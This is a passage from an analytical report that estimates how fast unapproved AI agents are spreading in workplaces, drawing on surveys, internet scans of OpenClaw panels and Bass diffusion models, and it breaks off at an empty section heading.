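RPA shows a similar pattern. In 2018, 67% of respondents had started using it, but only 4% had passed 50 robots. Delay explains some of that gap, because firms that started recently have had little time to build 50 robots, but it can't explain all of it. In 2016, 45% of respondents had started, and four years later only 13% had more than 50 automations. Even if all the firms at that scale had started by 2016, more than two thirds of the early starters would still not have passed 50. This is only a rough check, because the surveys had different respondents.

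The 50-robot threshold exaggerates the gap somewhat. A company with 200 employees may never need that many, and the two retail banks show that a well-designed set of robots can be less than a third the size of a poorly designed one. Still, many firms in the surveys were large, and Deloitte was surprised that so few had scaled.

Fichman and Kemerer argue that a large gap is more likely when a technology has knowledge barriers or increasing returns to adoption, meaning that it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Knowledge barriers fit RPA better, because a firm can buy a licence in a day but then has to learn how to design, run and repair robots. In Deloitte's 2017 survey, 63% of organisations planned to hire an outside partner, and only 15% planned to manage without external support. Two years later, 59% of firms running pilots thought they lacked the staff or skills to deliver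 their plans.

### What held the robots back

Neither cost nor opposition from staff seems to have been the main obstacle. In 2017, firms that had implemented or scaled RPA reported earning back their investment in just under a year, and only 3% of them had met employee resistance.

The most common complaint was that processes vary. A robot needs instructions for every keystroke, but Deloitte found that procedures which looked standard on paper often differed between countries or business units. In Deloitte's *The robots are waiting*, which covers the 2018 survey, 32% of respondents named this "process fragmentation" as the biggest barrier to scaling, and it remained the top barrier in the next three surveys. Fragmentation splits the work into many small tasks, each of which needs its own robot. Deloitte often saw an average value of about $50,000 per automated task, so a robot of medium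 complexity, which took four to 24 weeks to put in place, was not worth building at the slow end of that range.

Robots also needed access to company systems, which many IT departments were wary of granting. IT departments also set up the infrastructure, tested the robots and approved them for live use. Among firms that had implemented RPA, only 31% described their IT department as supportive in 2017, rising to 57% a year later and 72% in 2021–22, though the first two figures are based on only 32 and 81 responses. In the year when IT support nearly doubled, the share of firms with more than 50 robots rose by only one percentage point, so IT support was not enough to get firms to that scale, at least not immediately.

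Robots also needed maintenance, since moving a button or renaming a menu can break one without anyone noticing, according to *UFO2*. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (2025), a survey of research on agents that operate phones, says repairs take professionals considerable time. Both works present these weaknesses as reasons to use agents instead, and neither measures how many hours of maintenance a typical robot needs. Maintenance also isn't among the eight barriers in Deloitte's 2018 chart, so its importance is plausible but hard to quantify.

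It matters for a forecast because upkeep grows with the stock. If a team has *H* hours a month and each robot needs *m* hours of repairs, the team can keep at most *H*/*m* robots running. Imagine three developers with 360 hours a month between them. Each robot takes 160 hours to build and four hours a month to maintain. At first they can build 2.25 robots a month, but once they have 45, half of their time goes on repairs and they can build only about 1.1. At 90 robots they have no time to build any more. If *B* is the number of hours needed to build a robot, the stock after *t* months is

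*N*(*t*) = (*H*/*m*) × (1 − e^(−*mt*/*B*))

In this example, the team takes 28 months to reach 45 robots and another 28 to reach about 68. Growth slows toward a limit even if the firm still has hundreds of tasks worth automating. The firm can raise that limit by hiring developers, repairing robots faster or retiring those no longer worth maintaining.

### Robots built outside the central team

Business departments led much of the early work on RPA. In 2016, only 15% of Deloitte's respondents described their RPA programme as part of a wider corporate initiative. By 2017 the share was 64%, while another 33% said their own operation was driving the programme. Gartner noted in 2020 that vendors had won over finance and operations chiefs, and predicted that nearly half of new RPA customers would come from outside IT by 2024. These buyers in a sense bypassed the IT department, but they were senior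 managers with budgets, and many later needed IT's help.

There is much less evidence on robots that ordinary employees built. In 2021–22, Deloitte asked about "citizen-led development", in which staff outside IT use low-code tools to build simple automations for their own work. Of the firms that were automating, 16% had adopted it and another 27% planned to within three years. It was more common among firms with over ten automations (24%) than among those still running pilots (9%). But Deloitte's definition covers only IT-sanctioned tools, so the survey leaves out the employees who most resemble users of shadow IT.

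The figures also don't measure how many robots were ungoverned, because executives could report only the programmes they knew about. Indirect evidence suggests that control was often weak. In 2020, only 37% of organisations told Deloitte that they had appropriate standards under the control of a centre of excellence, a central team that oversees automation. The other 63% may have had other standards, and firms with only a few robots have little need for a centre of excellence, but at least some of these organisations had probably lost track of a robot.

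Deloitte advised having the central team build the valuable automations and set the rules, while employees automated small tasks that the team would never get round to. Telkomsel, an Indonesian telecommunications company, took a similar approach by creating citizen developer roles outside its centre of excellence. It automated around 100 processes after starting in January 2020.

### Which of these limits still apply to agents

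Changed screens should disrupt agents much less than RPA bots. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a comparison of RPA and agents in healthcare, cites earlier research in which agents adapted better when an interface changed. In the example above, cutting upkeep from four hours a month to one would raise the ceiling from 90 to 360. If setting up an agent also took one day instead of four weeks, the team would reach half of the higher ceiling in under six months. When employees set up their own agents, the central team's hours no longer limit the number of agents.

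The robots' fragility may also have limited how many forgotten ones kept running, because a robot will probably stop working when someone redesigns a screen it uses. A forgotten agent may adapt to the new screen and continue working with its access intact. If so, the retirement rate will be lower for agents than for robots, and ungoverned agents will build up faster.

Plain-language instructions also lower the knowledge barrier. *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* gives the example of Apple's Shortcuts, a phone automation tool that many people give up on because complicated sequences are too hard to set up. An agent needs no such sequence and can handle some variation between cases. That could make it worthwhile to automate the many tasks that were too small to justify a robot. But someone still has to know how the work is actually done, and an agent that follows an outdated procedure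 may make the same mistake in more places.

Running costs and errors limit agents more than robots. A robot repeats its script cheaply, whereas an agent has to call a language model as it works. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes agents that rely entirely on a model as flexible but inefficient and inconsistently accurate. Models have improved since then, so accuracy is probably less of a problem now. The paper proposes recording successful runs and reusing them, which would make agents more reliable but could bring back some of the maintenance that scripts need. Checking an agent's work also takes time, although the owner of an unapproved agent may skip it.

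Someone still has to grant access to an agent that needs its own account or a connection to a protected system. An employee who runs an agent under their own login skips this step, because the agent uses access the employee already has.

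## How far have unapproved chatbots and agents spread at work?

Chatbots spread through offices faster than any of the older tools, and much of that use had no approval. In a March 2026 survey of workers who already used AI, about half had at some point used an AI tool without their IT or security team's explicit approval. The evidence on agents is much more limited. Of two figures widely quoted as shares of employees, 22% is actually a share of companies, and 29% comes from a survey of security managers. The best dated counts of a single agent are for OpenClaw, and they include only copies that anyone could find from the internet. The number of these copies doubled every day or two in late January 2026, then fell by over a third between April and July.

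### Chatbots reached most office workers within about two years

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis, 75% of knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information) used generative AI at work. Chatbots reached that share of workers in about two years, whereas robotic process automation and similar tools took at least four years to reach a similar share of organisations.

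The same study found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work, which would be about 59% of all knowledge workers. Some employers allow this and others have no rule about it, so the figure doesn't directly measure unapproved use. Among the AI users, 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks, but they may have worried more about looking replaceable than about breaking a rule.

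A 2025 global study of 48,000 people, also cited by Canale and Soulis, found that 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. Its best-known finding is that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That 44% includes misuse of approved tools, such as pasting customer records into the company's own chatbot where policy forbids it. In the same study, 61% avoided revealing when they had used AI, which is a reason to think all these percentages are underestimates.

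For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a research firm surveyed 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries in March 2026. Of the workers, 52% said they had at some point used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team, and 24% said they did so regularly. All the workers surveyed had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the share among workers in general is probably lower. The 52% would also include someone who tried an unapproved tool once in 2023, so the 24% is a better guide to current use.

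The answers varied by country, from 67% in the United States to 32% in Germany and 31% in France. But if the workers were spread across countries in the same proportions as the whole panel, only about 50 of them were in Germany, so the German figure could easily be off by 13 points.

The 59%, 44% and 52% come from surveys with different questions and different groups of respondents, so they don't give a growth rate, even though they look like a dip and a recovery when put in order by year. Okta could produce a growth rate by asking a similar sample the same question in 2027.

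Okta's survey suggests that workers pick up the habit from their teams. Of those who used unapproved tools, 78% said that their team already used them and considered it normal. Such copying produces the steep part of an S-curve. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval, whereas an older study of IT rules had found that 80% of rule-breakers were unaware of it. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because people who still don't know that a tool needs approval can't report using it without approval.

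### When the employer approves the tool

Unapproved use can fall without anyone changing how they work. If 100 employees use private chatbot accounts and their firm then buys a company licence, the number of unapproved users drops to zero once they all switch accounts. Unapproved use can also rise overnight if a firm bans tools that its employees already use and they carry on as before. Canale and Soulis mention that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023, after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

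However, company tools do not always replace public ones. In the 2025 global study, 70% of the employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both.

Security managers also saw private use growing. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026) reports that, in surveys of data security decision-makers, the share of employees using personal credentials to access generative AI for work rose from 53% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, and the share using personal devices rose from 48% to 57%. Over the same year, the share of organisations putting specific controls on generative AI rose from 39% to 47%. The employee figures are managers' reports, so part of the rise could come from managers paying more attention. The rise is still evidence against a quick move to company accounts, at least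 up to summer 2025.

Among Okta's respondents who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. An employer could meet those needs by buying a better tool, but employees would probably still find their own accounts easier to use if the new tool had a more awkward login or more restrictions.

### What firms found when they looked

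Several security vendors surveyed organisations about their AI tools in 2026. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) describes research by ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, in which 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they had expected. Of those that had predicted five or fewer, 30% had at least 16. They had expected about a third of their employees to be using AI day to day, but the median was 58%.

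The undercount here is much smaller than the one for cloud services, where vendors found 10 to 17 times as many services as IT departments had guessed. ThreatDown's figures imply a ratio of about 1.8 for users, and of at least three for tools at the organisations whose estimates were furthest off. The user ratio could not have exceeded about three, because the estimate was 33% and the true share cannot be more than 100%. A catalogue of AI tools is also far shorter than Netskope's list of 36,000 cloud services.

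*Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a count of tools by Reco, another security vendor. Reco found that 80% of AI tools operated without IT oversight and estimated that small and medium-sized businesses had 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. The 80% may include approved tools, since those can lack oversight too. The 414 could be different products, or it could be installations, many of them of the same product. This figure for smaller firms may also be an extrapolation, since Muncaster describes Reco's telemetry as coming from large enterprises. The count covers AI tools of every kind, and agents may be a small part of it.

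Two other surveys asked about agents specifically. The access-security company Pathlock surveyed 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May 2026, and 51% of organisations were not confident that they knew about all the AI agents in their systems, according to SecureWorld. Yet 90% of the executives Okta surveyed were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. Both results could be true if executives think they can see chatbots but have doubts about agents. Okta's respondents were also more senior, so they may have had less direct contact with the problem.

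The data protection company Veeam asked organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa whether employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. Gibson (2026) reports in *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* that 67% said yes, rising to 79% in Germany. Yet in Okta's survey, German workers were among the least likely to use unapproved AI. An organisation can answer yes to Veeam's question because of one employee, so a country can have many affected firms but few workers using unapproved AI. German managers may also be stricter about what counts as tracked.

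In Okta's survey, 68% of workers said they used agents. But the questions gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent, and many people use Copilot only to draft text and answer questions, so the 68% includes an unknown number of people who were using a chatbot. The figure also doesn't show whether the agents were approved. Multiplying it by the 52% who had used unapproved tools would not give the share using unapproved agents, because a worker's unapproved tool and agent may be different programs.

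### One in five customers, retold as nearly one in four employees

OpenClaw is the agent whose unapproved spread is best documented. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as free software called Clawdbot. After Anthropic raised a trademark complaint, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read email, edit files, control a web browser and run commands.

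In late January, the security company Token Security spent less than a week looking for Clawdbot among its customers. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reports that 22% of them had employees actively using it. Steinberger described the project that month as about two months old, so it had spread quickly.

The figure counts organisations with at least one user. It is probably a minimum for this group of customers, since an employee can run the agent on a personal laptop and connect it to the company's Slack. But Token's customers buy a product that controls what AI agents and other software can access, so they may have more agents than most companies.

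The result is hard to reconcile with the interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations, which found no evidence of unapproved agents. If 22% of those organisations had them, about six should have turned up, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 800. The difference probably comes from both the kind of organisation and the method, since electricity and water companies tend to be more cautious than software firms and interviews can miss agents.

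Business of Tech, a news programme for companies that manage other firms' IT, soon misreported the finding. It stated that about 22% of employees at Token's customers were using OpenClaw, then called this "nearly a quarter of employees". It credited an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, so the error may have started there or in the programme's summary. Token's own headline ends "One in Five Have it Installed", which leaves unclear what the one in five refers to.

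The two versions could differ by a factor of 1,000. Suppose Token had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, and just one person at each of 22 customers used the agent. It would then be in use at 22% of customers, but by only 0.022% of employees. If 22% of employees had been using it, these 100 firms alone would have had 22,000 users, about as many as all the copies then visible on the internet. That makes the retold version very implausible, but doesn't disprove it, because plenty of copies were not visible.

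Business of Tech also used the wrong version to tell its audience that 22% unsanctioned adoption meant "22% qualified leads" for an approved alternative. An IT provider that planned for 220 users in a firm of 1,000 might have found one or none.

### Microsoft's 29% of employees

The other common figure for unapproved agents comes from Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a security report that also promotes Microsoft's product for managing agents. A graphic in the report says 29% of employees use unsanctioned AI agents for work tasks, "according to a 2025 survey". Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, repeats this as a fact about employees and gives the source only in a footnote.

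The survey ran online from 16 July to 11 August 2025. Its 1,725 respondents were data security leaders, not a sample of ordinary employees asked whether they used agents. *Cyber Pulse* identifies the respondents in its main text, but a reader who sees only the graphic or the blog's main text would assume that employees had answered.

It is also unclear what the 29% measures. It might be the average of respondents' estimates for their own workforces, like the figures for personal credentials in the same research. Or it might be the share of respondents who said some of their employees had used such agents, which would make it a share of organisations, like Token's 22%.

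Read literally, the 29% figure seems too high. The 2025 global study found that 58% of employees regularly used any AI tool for work, so 29% using unsanctioned agents would equal half of all regular AI users, months before OpenClaw became popular. Security leaders may well have counted chatbots as agents. The figure is best treated as evidence that security managers were already worried in summer 2025, not as a starting point for forecasting the share of employees who use unsanctioned agents.

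### Developers are well ahead of everyone else

Software developers took up agents early, and their tools leave traces that researchers can count. One source of these traces is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent a tool, such as database search. The agent sends the server a request, and the server does the work and returns the result. Of 500 public MCP servers that Reco examined, half could run commands directly on the computer.

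Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The MCP standard didn't exist before November 2024, so adoption among these developers went from zero to about half in less than two years. The same vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI footprint.

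The 50.8% measures the share of developers who have equipped an AI program with extra tools, with or without permission. An installed MCP server doesn't prove that a developer uses an unapproved agent. The developer may have set it up for an approved coding assistant, or tried it once and forgotten it. One developer can also have ten servers and a single agent.

Canale and Soulis also cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It estimated that between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects used coding agents. A project counts even if only one contributor uses an agent, so the share of programmers who use them could be higher or lower. Many of the projects may have no employer behind them. Unlike a scan of laptops, the study can detect agents that run on a cloud service, such as GitHub's own cloud agent, which leaves no trace on the developer's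 machine.

These figures describe developers and shouldn't be extended to other staff. In an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads. If half of a firm's developers have an MCP server, very few of its accountants are likely to have one. Accountants are more likely to build agents in the office software they already use. Microsoft's usage data covers those agents, but the developer counts don't.

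### Counting OpenClaw from the outside

OpenClaw has a browser-based control panel that, by default, can be opened only on the computer running the agent. Some users change this setting, or run the agent on a rented server, so that they can reach the panel from anywhere. Its login page is then visible to the whole internet. Companies such as Censys and Bitsight routinely scan internet addresses worldwide and record what responds, so they can count these pages. Most of the panels still require a password or a token.

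OpenClaw's first release with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on 7 April. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number grew from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. Censys's latest count, apparently from July, was lower, at just over 54,000 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*).

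Bitsight's independent scans support the early part of this curve. Cruz reports in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that Bitsight had seen almost 1,000 instances by 27 January and that the number online rose by 177% the next day. Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked on the 27th, so publicity probably drove the jump. By 8 February, after 13 days of scanning, Bitsight had seen a running total of more than 30,000 distinct instances, including copies that people had already switched off.

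Other published counts are much higher. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 exposed instances. In late March, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview and got almost half a million, according to Claw Times' repost of the interview. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, repeats the half-million figure. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that a Censys search on 31 March returned 63,070, and it includes the exact query.

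| Date in 2026 | Count | Scanner | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | Panels online |
| 27 January | almost 1,000 | Bitsight | Instances seen since 1 January |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Panels with either of two page titles |
| 8 February | over 30,000 | Bitsight | Distinct instances seen in 13 days |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Instances |
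| Late March | almost 500,000 | Censys, searched by Maor | Unclear |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | Recently confirmed instances on four ports |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | Panels online |
| July (probably) | over 54,000 | Censys | Panels online |

Maor's result is eight times what CyberDesserts got from the same database within days, and nearly six times Censys's own count in April. The most likely explanation is a broader search. SecurityScorecard's numbers may be high partly because it counts instances instead of addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an earlier SecurityScorecard count of 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or 1.4 per address.

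Mixing these sources can produce a trend that didn't happen. Censys's counts quadrupled between the end of January and early April. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, and credits warnings and better settings, but it compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with Censys's 63,070. Some operators may well have closed their panels in March, but more people must have been opening new ones.

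Even Censys's counts are not fully consistent. The January search covered only pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed any that already used the new OpenClaw name. The search on 31 March covered only four ports (numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), so it would have missed panels on other ports. The increase from 63,070 to 85,478 a week later may therefore be partly due to different search methods.

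Subject to those cautions, the count doubled every 5.6 days on average from 11 January to 7 April, but growth slowed sharply over that period. The doubling time was about a day and a half in the last week of January and 33 days from 31 January to 7 April. After that the count fell.

In the week to 31 January, the number of panels doubled every day and a half, reaching 21,639. At that rate, there would have been about nine billion by the end of February, more than the number of people in the world. Growth this fast can only last for the first days of a fashionable product, so it can't be used to forecast even a month ahead.

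The fall after April may not mean that fewer people used OpenClaw. When an owner blocks outside access, the agent disappears from the scan but keeps running with the same permissions. Many operators reportedly used a Cloudflare relay service that never exposed the panel directly. But abandoned copies can stay in the count for a long time. When Censys tracked four older business products from January 2024 to May 2026, the share of installations on the oldest versions barely changed.

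Most exposed copies also can't be tied to an employer. About half of those found on 31 March were on the Chinese cloud services Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which host start-ups and hobbyists as well as established companies. Bitsight traced copies to healthcare, finance, insurance and government organisations, but the largest group was in the technology sector, which includes companies that rent out servers. The scans are good evidence of how quickly one agent can spread among enthusiasts but much weaker evidence of how many employees run it at work.

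Censys also counts internet addresses that expose any of a wider group of 44 AI products. The count rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, a doubling time of 12.7 months. A preview from Censys (2026) used 43 products and gave higher totals, about 183,000 and 294,000, which imply a doubling time of 13.2 months. Changing the product list changed the totals by about a tenth but hardly affected the growth rate.

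OpenClaw accounts for much of that growth. It had no exposed panels in October 2025 and over 54,000 by about July 2026. If the total includes those panels and they have their own addresses, they make up about half of the increase, and the other products grew by only 30% in nine months, a doubling time of just under two years. That is close to the rate for cloud services inside companies, whose number doubled every 22 or 23 months from 2013 to 2015. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the recent figures count servers on the internet, and many of these run n8n, a general automation platform that people also use without agents.

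### Which measures give a growth rate

The table sorts the main measures by what they count. "Reliability" is how well each one measures the quantity in the first column, which is seldom the number of unsanctioned agents.

| What it counts | Figure | Date | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users who bring their own tools | 78% | 2024 | Canale and Soulis | Fair: large sample, but approval unclear |
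| Employees who broke AI policy | 44% | 2025 | Canale and Soulis | Fair: large sample, but people may hide it |
| Employees using personal credentials for AI | 53%, then 58% | 2024, 2025 | Microsoft | Weak: reported by security managers |
| AI-using workers who ever used an unapproved tool | 52% | March 2026 | Okta | Fair: clear question, small sample |
| Unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees | 414 | August 2026 | Muncaster | Weak: vendor estimate, unit unclear |
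| Employees using unsanctioned agents | 29% | July–August 2025 | Microsoft | Very weak: employees were not the respondents |
| Organisations with untracked AI workflows | 67% | September 2026 | Gibson | Weak: one workflow is enough |
| Organisations with a Clawdbot user | 22% | January 2026 | Balilti | Fair, for one vendor's customers |
| Developers with an MCP server | 50.8% | By 2026 | Canale and Soulis | Fair, for one vendor's data |
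| GitHub projects using coding agents | 22.2–28.7% | By 2026 | Canale and Soulis | Fair, but includes approved use |
| Exposed OpenClaw panels | 2 to 85,478, then over 54,000 | January–July 2026 | Pogorelec, Sabin | Good for exposure, poor for use at work |
| Addresses exposing AI software | 164,088 to 267,915 | October 2025–July 2026 | Pogorelec | Good for exposure, but not only agents |

Only the two Censys series give a usable doubling time. The OpenClaw series covers a single product during a craze, so it is better evidence of how fast one agent can spread than of how fast agents in general will multiply. The series for all AI software covers a broader group over a longer period. Its doubling time of 12.7 months is more sensible to compare with older technologies, as long as the 23.5-month figure that excludes OpenClaw is given alongside it.

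Microsoft's figures for personal credentials also cover two dates, but a share of 58% cannot double. Token's 22% and the developers' 50.8% both started from zero, where the growth formula is undefined. A second measurement would fix that. If Token checked the same customers again for any unapproved agent, and reported the number of agents as well as the number of firms, it could provide the first direct growth rate for the stock of unapproved agents.

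## What do the earlier curves predict for agents?

If unapproved agents multiply at the rates that cloud services did, firms will have roughly two to ten times as many at the end of 2029 as they have now. Gartner's forecast for large companies, which includes approved agents, amounts to a ten-thousandfold increase in three years. The estimate based on cloud services is only as reliable as the comparison between agents and older technologies, and Gartner's announcement gives no method for its forecast.

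### Forecasting by analogy

A new product has no sales history, so forecasters often choose older products that resemble it, work out how quickly each of them spread, and apply those growth rates to the new product. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, describe a forecast of satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999. Managers judged that the pattern would look more like cable subscriptions in the 1980s than sales of colour televisions in the 1960s. The results were promising, but the forecasters had only five observations to test them against.

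The adoption curve of an older technology can be used to estimate how fast agents will spread, but not the level at which their adoption will stop growing. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) warns that older products are unlikely to give a reliable ceiling, because market sizes change over time. It adds that the method may be inadvisable for a radical innovation, whose growth may not resemble that of any older product. It isn't clear whether agents count as radical. Employees get them in much the same way as they got chatbots, and use them for some of the jobs that firms gave to software robots, but agents can choose their own actions and those robots could not.

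Forecasting the number of unapproved agents requires estimating how many people use them and how many each user runs. Researchers who study the spread of products make a similar distinction between adoptions and sales. A household that buys three televisions counts as one adoption and three sales. Most of their models describe adoptions, so there is far more research to draw on for estimating the number of users than the number of agents per user.

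### The Bass model

The standard equation for adoptions is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that people take up a new product for two reasons. Some respond to outside influence, such as news or advertising, and others imitate people who already have the product. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted the product *t* years after launch. The model then says that

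dF/dt = (p + qF(t)) × (1 − F(t))

The left side is the speed at which the share is rising. On the right, 1 − F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who still don't have the product, and p + qF(t) is the annual rate at which they take it up. The coefficient p measures outside influence and stays the same throughout. The coefficient q measures imitation, and it is multiplied by F(t) because a person with more users around them has more people to copy. If nobody has the product at launch, the solution is

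F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

where e is the constant 2.718.

In an office, p would cover an analyst who reads about an agent and installs it, and q would cover a colleague who sees it working and asks for a copy. Building agent tools into software that everyone already has would probably raise p in particular.

The usual textbook values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. They are the averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) confirms these averages.

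Three years after launch, (p+q)t is 0.41 × 3 = 1.23, and e^(−1.23) is 0.292. The numerator is 1 − 0.292 = 0.708, and the denominator is 1 + 12.67 × 0.292 = 4.70, because q/p is 12.67. Dividing gives 0.15, so about 15% of eventual adopters have the product by then. The share is 3.6% after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. If only 40% of employees will ever use unapproved agents, 15% of eventual adopters is 6% of employees.

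### Other averages give very different curves

Kohli and colleagues estimated p and q for 32 household products sold in the United States and described their averages as similar to those of earlier studies. But those averages imply that only 3.5% of eventual adopters have a product after three years, less than a quarter of the textbook figure. Michelfelder and Morrin's *Predicting Sales and Revenues for New Ventures with Diffusion Models* cites another pair of p and q values, from a 2003 study by Pae and Lehmann, which implies 3.7%.

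| Basis | p | q | Share of eventual adopters after three years | Years until half have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook averages, 213 applications | 0.03 | 0.38 | 15% | 6.6 |
| Bass, 11 household products | 0.0167 | 0.33 | 8% | 8.9 |
| Kohli and colleagues, 32 household products | 0.0076 | 0.2759 | 3.5% | 12.9 |
| Pae and Lehmann | 0.0063 | 0.4282 | 3.7% | 9.8 |
| Personal computers | 0.0031 | 0.2532 | 1.4% | 17.3 |
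| Mobile phones | 0.0009 | 0.496 | 0.6% | 12.7 |
| Workplace chatbots (rough fit) | 0.03 | 2.8 | 98% | 1.6 |

The chatbot row is a rough estimate. Chatbots reached about 75% of knowledge workers in roughly two years. If everyone in that group will eventually use one and p is 0.03, q must be about 2.8, more than seven times the textbook value. A single observation can't separate p from q, so the true split could be quite different, but under any plausible split chatbots spread much faster than refrigerators did. A chatbot is free to try and available in a browser, whereas most of the products in these studies were a significant expense for a household.

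A forecaster can treat agents as a new product or as the next generation of chatbots. Several studies that Muller and Peres review in *Innovation Diffusion* found that p and q stay roughly constant from one generation of a technology to the next, while the market grows. If agents are the next generation of chatbots, these findings make chatbots the right precedent and imply that agents will spread very quickly. Other research finds that products in general have been spreading faster over the decades. Muller and Peres describe one proposed reconciliation, which is that newer products take off sooner but then grow at the same rate.

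Chatbots are the closer precedent for how people obtain agents, but agents will probably spread more slowly than chatbots did. An agent needs access to files, accounts or a command line to be much use, and many employees will hesitate to grant that access or won't know how. Developers have adopted agent tools about as fast as office workers adopted chatbots, but there is little sign yet that other staff have adopted them as quickly without approval.

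### How many people might use unapproved agents?

Estimating the number of users from either curve requires a ceiling, meaning the number of people who might eventually run an unapproved agent. In Okta's 2026 survey, 24% of workers who used AI said they regularly used unapproved tools, and 52% had done so at least once. For a firm with 1,000 workers who use AI, those shares suggest a rough ceiling of 240 to 520 people. Three years after launch, the textbook curve would give 36 to 78 users, and the chatbot curve would give 235 to 510.

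Most of this very wide range comes from the choice of precedent. The ceiling could also be too high or too low. Some people who paste text into an unapproved chatbot would never let a program send email for them, but people who never saw much point in a chatbot might use a tool that does a whole task.

It is also unclear what starting date to use. The Bass model describes growth only after a product has taken off, and many products sell little for years before that. Kohli and colleagues found that the gap between a finished invention and noticeable sales averaged 8.3 years, and was 23 years for the dishwasher. Possible starting dates for agents include November 2024, when Anthropic published its standard for connecting agents to tools, and January 2026, when OpenClaw became popular.

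With the first date, agents are now about two years along the textbook curve, and the number of users would grow 3.9-fold over the next three years. With the second, they are about one year along, and the number would grow 6.5-fold over the same period. Both forecasts use the same equation and coefficients.

### From users to agents

The stock of unapproved agents is

N(t) = M × F(t) × a(t)

where M is the number of people who will eventually use them, F(t) is the share who already do, and a(t) is the average number of agents per user. Growth in the last two terms multiplies. If the number of users triples and each user runs three times as many agents, the stock grows ninefold. In terms of doubling times,

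1/T(stock) = 1/T(users) + 1/T(agents per user)

so two layers that each double every 22 months produce a stock that doubles every 11.

Nobody has published a growth rate for the number of unapproved agents per user. The best substitute is past growth in the number of tools, rather than the number of people using them. The longest such record is for cloud services, whose number per company doubled about every 22 months up to late 2015. Those counts left out extra copies of the same product, so a forecast based only on the 22-month rate in effect assumes that employees won't start running several copies of the same agent.

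The table takes the number of unapproved agents at the end of 2026 as 100, because nobody knows the real number.

| End of year | Doubling every 22 months | Doubling every 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 146 | 213 |
| 2028 | 213 | 454 |
| 2029 | 311 | 966 |

There are two better reasons to use the 11-month doubling time than its match with Cisco's doubtful count of cloud services. The number of agents would double that fast if users and agents per user each doubled at the cloud rate. The number of internet addresses exposing AI software also doubled recently in a similar time, 12.7 months. Growth at that rate would take the index to 713.

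Even 311 may be too high for the slow case, because the growth in cloud services that gave us the 22-month rate did not last three years at that pace. From the end of 2013 to late 2016, Skyhigh's average rose to 228% of its starting value and Netskope's to 260%. A sensible range for the end of 2029 is therefore about 230 to 970. On that range, a company with 40 unapproved agents today would have about 90 to 390 by then.

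This range assumes that firms neither crack down on unapproved agents nor approve many of them. It also assumes that people keep creating nearly all the agents, and that firms and employees retire them at a steady rate. It isn't a confidence interval, and the true figure could easily fall outside it.

### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

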